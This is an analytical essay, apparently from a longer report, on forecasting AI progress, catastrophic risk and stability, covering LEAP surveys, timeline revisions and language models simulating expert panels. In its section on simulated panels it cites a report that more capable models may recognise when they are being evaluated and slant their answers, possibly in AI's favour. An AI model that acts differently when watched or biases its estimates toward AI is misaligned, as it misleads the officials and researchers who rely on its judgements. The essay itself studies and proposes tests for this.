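The tournament stopped collecting forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In June 2025, the institute launched the three-year Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to follow opinion as AI changes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of experts and the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) includes answers from 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists, 97 think tank researchers, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

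The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first misreported one of its forecasts. LEAP asked what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that "rapid progress" best described what had happened. The average expert answered 23 per cent, and the institute reported this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. But someone certain that 23 per cent of panellists would choose "rapid" would give the same answer while seeing no chance that most of them would. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

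#### Forecasts that lasted weeks

Events have already overtaken many of the panel's forecasts:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on hard coding problems | Experts, late 2025: 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Experts, spring 2026: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
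| AI helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics | Experts, 2025: 20% chance by 2030 | September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The coding forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The forecast's failure was less dramatic than the table suggests, since 33 per cent meant solving five out of 15 problems. The task-length forecast was close to being met while the survey was still open.

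In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), who sits on the panel, scored several groups' forecasts over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Forecasters did much better on the economy. Most had expected no large effect on growth or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. The economic result matters for domestic stability, which depends more on what AI does to jobs and institutions than on its test scores.

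Forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 have moved much less. The panel's first survey asked about this impact on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the answers to the same question nine months later, in April and May 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

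These averages include only people who answered both times, so changes in membership cannot explain the rise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that such repeated surveys may help analysts tell real changes of mind from noise. The surveys can't show whether a small change is the right size. Panellists may have thought that test scores reveal little about 2040, or they may have stayed close to their old answers out of habit.

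#### Catastrophe and authoritarian rule

One of the panel's surveys covered security and geopolitics. The ninth, in May and June 2026, came closest to covering domestic stability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts forecast how many of the ten largest economies a published democracy index would class as authoritarian in 2040. The index now classes two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert gave a 25 per cent chance that at least four would be in that class in 2040 if AI progressed rapidly.

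The same survey asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. These are the experts' medians:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Conditional forecasts like these should age better than single totals. The experts' overall estimate for 2050 was 2 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, a 25 per cent chance of rapid progress would produce that total:

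(0.25 × 5) + (0.75 × 1) = 2

A reader who now thinks rapid progress is 60 per cent likely can change the weights and get 3.4 per cent without a new survey. This figure is approximate, because the panel also considered moderate progress and medians don't combine exactly. A panel on stability could allow the same kind of update by rating each future separately from its probability. News about AI would then change the probabilities but leave many of the ratings usable.

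### A forecast revised within three months

Professional AI forecasters have also changed their estimates abruptly. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, regularly estimates when AI will automate the work of AI companies. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the forecasters' dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident.

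On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Even Kokotajlo, who had expected such AI soonest, had previously given only a 50 per cent chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

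Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is roughly 2 to the power of 0.8. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an effect that large by November.

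But METR said that it would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The same calculation then gives an AI effect of 1.2 to 2.4, and the lower figure would have been much less surprising. The group had good reason to revise its forecast, but much of the revision depends on using a figure from the middle of a wide range.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's report is evidence about automating AI research, not about what follows. AI that excels at AI research might still need data from other fields before it could surpass experts in them. Tadepalli also thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration. The first objection matters a great deal for Future A, because a lead in AI research would frighten rivals less if turning it into military or economic power took years.

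Only six months before this revision, the LEAP experts' median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050. They used a demanding definition that limited cost and required most panellists to agree. Even so, a minister would prepare for a very different decade depending on which group they consulted.

### Worried specialists or cautious generalists

One explanation for the gap in the 2022 tournament is that worried people were more likely to sign up. The MIT researchers suspected the same of their own panel. The tournament's organisers advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many readers consider AI a grave danger. In their notice there, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, they asked applicants about their views on existential risk.

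An older survey also suggests that results depend on who is recruited. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013 about AI that could do most human jobs. People who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI gave a mean chance of 18 per cent that such AI would lead to an existential catastrophe, and those who had attended one on general AI gave 24 per cent. The mean was 6 per cent among Greek AI researchers and 8 per cent among the most-cited authors in the field. All four groups' median dates for the arrival of such AI fell between 2040 and 2050, so different timelines can't explain much of the gap. The technical samples were small, though, and only a tenth of the Greek researchers replied.

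LEAP's results suggest the same. Its broader group of experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10 per cent, even assuming rapid progress. The AI specialists in the 2022 tournament had put it at 12 per cent without that assumption.

However, a link between specialism and worry doesn't show that the worry is mistaken. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were the least concerned about catastrophe. Worried people may be more likely to learn those ideas, but the ideas may also give people good reasons to worry.

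The other explanation is that generalists underrate change without precedent. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened. This works well when little changes, but it worked badly for forecasts of AI test results. In LEAP's late 2025 survey, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, but where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. The same weakness may affect other forecasters. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million questions in which crowds were generally well calibrated but systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

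Superforecasters can update their forecasts, however. By spring 2026 they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected, and their median date for artificial general intelligence was 2047. They also gave a 70 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the experts gave 62 per cent.

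There is strong evidence that generalists underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve, but that can't account for the whole gap between their estimates of catastrophic risk and those of specialists. In LEAP's figures, the risk by 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. In 2022, the gap between specialists and superforecasters was slightly more than fivefold. Different expectations about progress could explain nearly all of that gap only if superforecasters had been certain of slow progress and specialists certain of rapid progress. The two groups probably also disagreed about what powerful AI would do, and benchmark results provide very little evidence about who was right on that.

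An organiser can distinguish disagreement about whether a future will happen from disagreement about what would happen in it by asking about each separately. Suppose a generalist thinks Future A, in which one state is far ahead, is 10 per cent likely, and gives a 5 per cent chance of an attack on AI data centres in that future. A specialist gives 50 and 10 per cent. If such an attack could happen only in Future A, their overall estimates are 0.5 and 5 per cent, a tenfold gap. Once one state is plainly far ahead, they no longer disagree about whether Future A will happen, and only the twofold gap between 5 and 10 per cent remains.

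### Stability questions that events can settle

Nobody can score the claim that Future A is bad for crisis stability, so organisers can instead ask about events that such a future would make more or less likely. In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American policy research group, did this for three scenarios of technological tension between the United States and China. According to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020), the center broke the scenarios down into measures such as the level of trade between the two countries and the size of the Defense Department's AI grants. About 1,000 volunteers could then forecast these measures.

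Similar questions would suit the three kinds of stability, but each would miss something:

| Kind of stability | Question with a clear answer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis | Will a nuclear-armed state announce a higher nuclear alert before 2030? | Secret alerts, and announcements meant only as threats |
| Arms race | Will American or Chinese military spending rise by a third, after inflation, by 2030? | What the money buys, and private spending on AI |
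| Arms race | Will both countries sign a treaty limiting advanced AI, with inspections, by 2032? | Whether they obey it, and what they build instead |
| Domestic | Will a coup attempt take place in one of the ten largest economies by 2035? | A slow loss of trust, or a leader who takes power legally |

A proxy can even indicate the opposite of the real effect. A panel that forecast only military spending would count hard-to-find submarines as purely harmful, although they make crises safer.

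Exact wording can also exclude relevant events. In December 2025, the crowd forecast in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gave a 7 per cent chance that another country or organisation would permanently disable an American or allied satellite before 2027. Jamming a satellite for a few hours wouldn't count, although the experts in the King's study considered jamming one of the most dangerous technologies in a crisis.

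LEAP had the same problem in June 2026. Its experts had given a 50 per cent chance that the American, British or EU authorities would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Because the models had already been released, the suspension did not resolve the question, and anyone using the question to track relations between governments and AI companies would have recorded no change.

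*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) argues that the clear terms of tournament questions don't capture the messiness of real situations. For domestic order, organisers can at least ask many narrow questions at once. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares experts' and volunteers' forecasts of political events in the United States and tracks which questions have been resolved. But a broad measure may also miss what matters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, LEAP's panellists noted that average life satisfaction around the world barely moved during the 2008 financial crisis or the pandemic. A panel that used life satisfaction to measure domestic stability would have found almost no change during either.

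Questions about how one event affects another are even harder to test. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, distinguishes ordinary forecasts from conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If one state gains a large AI lead and an attack follows, nobody can observe whether the attack would have happened without the lead. Organisers can score the forecast that assumed the lead, but they can't test the estimate of how much the lead changed the risk, which a government needs when it chooses a policy.

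A vote of the panel will settle LEAP's question about artificial general intelligence. An organiser could likewise ask experts to predict how a later panel will rate crisis stability in 2030, and then score their predictions even if the rating is on a scale from −5 to +5. This is only a partial solution, because the experts would be forecasting expert opinion and could score well by predicting a mistake that the later panel makes. Asking about alerts and budgets in the same survey would give the organiser something to compare the later ratings with.

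## Panels in which language models stand in for experts

Some of LEAP's forecasts were out of date within weeks, and most panels answer far less often than LEAP does. SaferAI, a research group that works on measuring AI risk, needed eight weeks and $10,000 to have human experts estimate one scenario of AI-assisted cybercrime, according to its summary *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. A large cross-impact matrix can take even more work. Several teams have therefore asked a language model such questions, usually telling it to answer as multiple specialists.

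### One model as a panel of five

Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, had Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview simulate a workshop on Germany's energy transition to 2050. Its five personas, or descriptions of imaginary experts, covered policy, technology, infrastructure, society, and the European and global context. The workshop had five phases:

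1. The panel settled the scope, the time horizon and the rules of discussion.
2. It chose 15 descriptors, such as public acceptance and the role of hydrogen.
3. It defined three states for each descriptor, usually low, medium and high.
4. It filled in the cross-impact scores and gave each one a confidence code from 1 to 5.
5. It set the starting states for 2025, ruled out some combinations, and decided which descriptors could also change by chance.

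The fourth phase alone required 15 × 14 × 3 × 3 = 1,890 scores, each with its own code. Ross and Ross say a new set of scenarios takes days instead of months.

They told the model to make its experts argue and not agree too quickly, but the panel had to reach one outcome on every item. A single model wrote all five parts of the conversation, so the panel lacked the independent first answers of a Delphi. The panel left a better record than most human workshops do, with transcripts of more than 250,000 words in which anyone who doubts a score can look up the reasons for it.

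A cross-impact balance program then simulated the years to 2050 in 10,000 runs. Each run drew the scores at random around the agreed values, with a wider spread where confidence was low. Ross and Ross also added two kinds of shock. One changed the matrix to represent errors in the scores. The other changed the totals that determine which state is selected, and could carry over from one period to the next.

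The share of runs with emissions on course for net zero rose towards 2050. Ross and Ross define robustness as how often a scenario stays consistent under the shocks, but they don't report this for any scenario. The stress tests therefore show how the method works more than how robust the German scenarios are.

The runs also depend on the confidence codes, which the model chose itself. In the invented matrix for AI futures, Future A passes only if rivalry doesn't work against a single leader, and the panel scored that influence +1. Suppose a computer draws the score from a bell curve around +1 and gives several leaders the opposite score. In the German study, the lowest confidence code meant a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.5, which would eliminate Future A in about a quarter of the draws. The highest code meant 0.2, which would almost never eliminate it. A model that overstated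 its confidence would therefore make Future A look far more secure than it is.

All 10,000 runs started from the scores of one workshop. Repeating the workshop ten times, which is practical only with a simulated panel, would have shown how much the scores vary.

Ten simulated stakeholders, instructed to prefer pathways that reach net zero, next used multi-criteria scoring to choose one of four. An "industry" persona wanted faster grid expansion, a "civil society" persona cared more about public acceptance, and they settled on a compromise. The exercise lists the trade-offs clearly, but it is not evidence that real companies and campaigners would accept them.

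Ross and Ross report no comparison with a human panel. They cite earlier work on scenarios for the same German transition, co-written by Weimer-Jehle, that would have been an obvious benchmark.

### Matching what doctors had already agreed

Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro against expert consensus on 40 statements from six published sources, covering subjects such as concussion, back pain and high blood pressure. Its answers fully matched the published conclusion on 38 statements (95 per cent) and partly matched it on the other two. The paper's discussion section gives a different result for the same test, 84 per cent of 32 items, and doesn't explain the difference.

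In a second test, six sleep specialists and the model rated 20 statements about chronic insomnia. On 19 of them, the model's rating fell in the same broad band (agree, neutral or disagree) as the majority's. The exception was about a newer type of sleeping drug, which the model endorsed without reservation while the specialists worried about the lack of long-term data.

One facilitator prepared the questions, prompted the model and judged whether its answers matched. A second judge would have made the results more convincing. Both authors worked for Google, which funded the study of its own model.

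Agreement on direction is also an easy test to pass. If specialists endorse 17 of 20 statements, someone who agrees with everything will match them on 17. Matching answers can rest on different reasons. When Speed and Metwally put statements about strength training to less experienced trainers, 65 per cent of the answers pointed the same way as the senior experts', but only 38 per cent of the reasons followed similar logic. In the insomnia test, none of the model's reasons were based on experience or practicality, while the specialists used both kinds.

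The third stage used hybrid panels on endurance and strength training. Six senior experts answered each questionnaire, and the model answered separately as an extra respondent. It differed from the experts on only four of 159 strength-training topics, and all four called for practical judgement. In the endurance study, it chose "neutral" much less often than people did. A model that chooses "neutral" too rarely would be a poor guide to Future C, where the evidence may not justify a firm view.

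### Human and simulated estimates of cyber risk

SaferAI's comparison is closer to the subject of AI and stability, and its questions required numbers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, broke each of nine scenarios into four factors:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

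They split the chance of success into the steps an attack needs and first estimated every factor without AI. Experts then judged how the factors would change if attackers had AI that could solve security test problems up to a given difficulty.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes its expert panel, which covered one scenario, as a modified Delphi. Nine of the 43 specialists approached took part. Each made as many as 50 estimates, discussed them in a meeting led by superforecasters, and then answered again. For every estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range.

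Murray and colleagues simulated a panel by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas. They used one round because further rounds had not improved its estimates. Its probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average and within 15 per cent at worst. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower than theirs.

Such gaps compound because the factors are multiplied together. Three of the four are quantities, so a simulated panel that put each of those at half the human figure would produce a total one-eighth as large. In the comparison itself, the human panel's estimate of how much AI would increase the harm was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one. A reader who saw only the close match on probabilities would get the wrong impression of the overall estimates.

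The simulated experts also disagreed less with each other than the humans did. The humans' estimates had longer tails for more capable AI, meaning that they assigned more probability to extreme harm. The simulated estimates didn't show this pattern, and sometimes implied that AI able to solve a harder problem would help attackers less than AI that could solve only easier ones.

Murray and colleagues used the simulated panel for the other eight scenarios, and one specialist checked for implausible values. They call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers in decisions.

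A reader commenting on SaferAI's summary argued that experts should estimate the total harm directly, because multiplying separate factors misses how profitable attacks attract more attackers and heavy losses lead to better defences. SaferAI's team replied that narrow questions make it more likely that everyone imagines the same scenario, and that they hope to try both approaches. The objection applies equally to wars, since a state's chance of attacking depends on how its rival prepares.

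Human panels are also an uncertain standard of comparison. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) repeated an earlier SaferAI study in which two human panels had differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. A panel simulated with GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one of them, closer than the two human panels were to each other. A panel simulated with Claude Opus 4.1 differed from the same human panel by 12.8 points.

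### Ten experts with one set of errors

Averaging several experts helps because their separate errors partly cancel, but errors they share remain. If *ρ* is the average correlation between the errors of *N* panellists, the panel is worth this many independent forecasters:

*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model on 50 yes-or-no questions. At that correlation, ten copies are equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent forecasters. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.68, or about 1.5. A simulated market of ten copies got 67.6 per cent of the questions right, while a single copy got 70.2 per cent. The difference is within the margin of error, but ten copies were evidently not much better than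 one.

Personas are supposed to supply the missing variety. Lorenz and Fritz tested this by changing either the persona or the model:

| Average difference between estimates | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas, same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Same persona, different models | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

One round of feedback made each panel look almost unanimous, even though a model from another company would still have answered more than four points away. This is an extreme case of Dalkey's "too much convergence". Lorenz and Fritz advise judging uncertainty from the first-round spread and the gap between models rather than from the final spread.

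Suppose seven simulated experts rate Future A's effect on crises at −3, −3, −2, −3, −3, −2 and −3. The middle half of these ratings runs from −3 to −2, compared with −4 to +1 for the seven invented human experts. A minister might read this narrow range as firm consensus. If a second model then rates the same future between 0 and +1, most of the apparent agreement came from the choice of model.

Several models make a better panel than one model playing several personas, but different models also tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions with known answers, and reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training text and similar training methods as likely reasons.

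These correlations probably exaggerate the models' shared faults. Two excellent forecasters who work separately might both give 30 per cent to events that do have a 30 per cent chance. They would miss by the same amount on every question, so their errors would be perfectly correlated although neither had made a mistake. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the related point that two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more than a simple baseline predicts, even if neither depends on the other. A fair test would compare ten simulated experts with ten human ones on the same questions. The experiment with personas avoids this problem because it compares the estimates directly.

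### Published answers and judgements about AI

A model may match a human panel because the panel's report was in its training data. Speed and Metwally told Gemini to use only sources from before each study, but an instruction cannot remove what a model learned in training, and all six studies were older than the model. The insomnia test reused questions from one of these studies, so the same doubt applies to it.

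Lorenz and Fritz reduced the problem by choosing two cyber studies published after their models' training data ended. They also repeated the 2018 ice-sheet panel, whose results the models could have read. For 2050 under high warming, the models' medians were about 65 mm of sea-level rise, roughly half the human median of 120 mm, so the models didn't simply copy the panel's results.

On a new panel about AI and stability, a language model would have no published answers to copy. But it could still mostly repeat the balance of opinion in its training text, which may reflect who publishes on AI races more than what would happen in one.

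A language model asked about the effects of AI is judging systems like itself, a problem that Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) call "epistemic circularity" in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They add that more capable models may become better at recognising when someone is evaluating them, and could slant their answers. Their report, co-written by Murray of SaferAI, draws on a workshop of 22 experts.

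SaferAI's simulated experts gave lower estimates of harm from AI than humans did, but this is only weak evidence of bias in AI's favour. The models' ice-sheet estimates for 2050 were also low, which such a bias would not obviously explain. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the earlier SaferAI study, Claude Opus 4.1 gave a higher estimate of the risk from AI than the human panels did. An organiser could test for favouritism by swapping the names of the AI systems in a question and checking whether the estimates change for no good reason.

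### Repeated runs and first drafts

The best argument for simulated panels is that organisers can run them again without reconvening a group of people. Lorenz and Fritz noticed that their models' estimates on one question about money were far below the human ones. The models' written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had averaged over all victims, when the question meant only those who paid. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1 came within 6 per cent of the human median at every level of AI capability. They also added newer observations to the ice-sheet briefing, which lowered GPT-5.1's medians by 11 to 28 per cent.

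An organiser could rerun the panel on Futures A, B and C, changing one assumption at a time, such as whether rivals can find each other's submarines, to see which ratings change. But repetition exposes only errors that vary from run to run, so it will not correct a bias that affects every run.

Simulated panels could also produce a quick first draft of a matrix to help people choose which scores to examine closely. Because the draft might lead them to the wrong scores, they should also check a random sample of the rest.

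Murray and colleagues worry that experts who review a finished model may drift towards its numbers. Experts can avoid this by scoring the crucial influences before they see the draft. Their disagreements with the model then show where either may be mistaken. Jackson and colleagues favour combining simulated and human experts, partly because officials may distrust a model's estimate even when it is as accurate as a person's.
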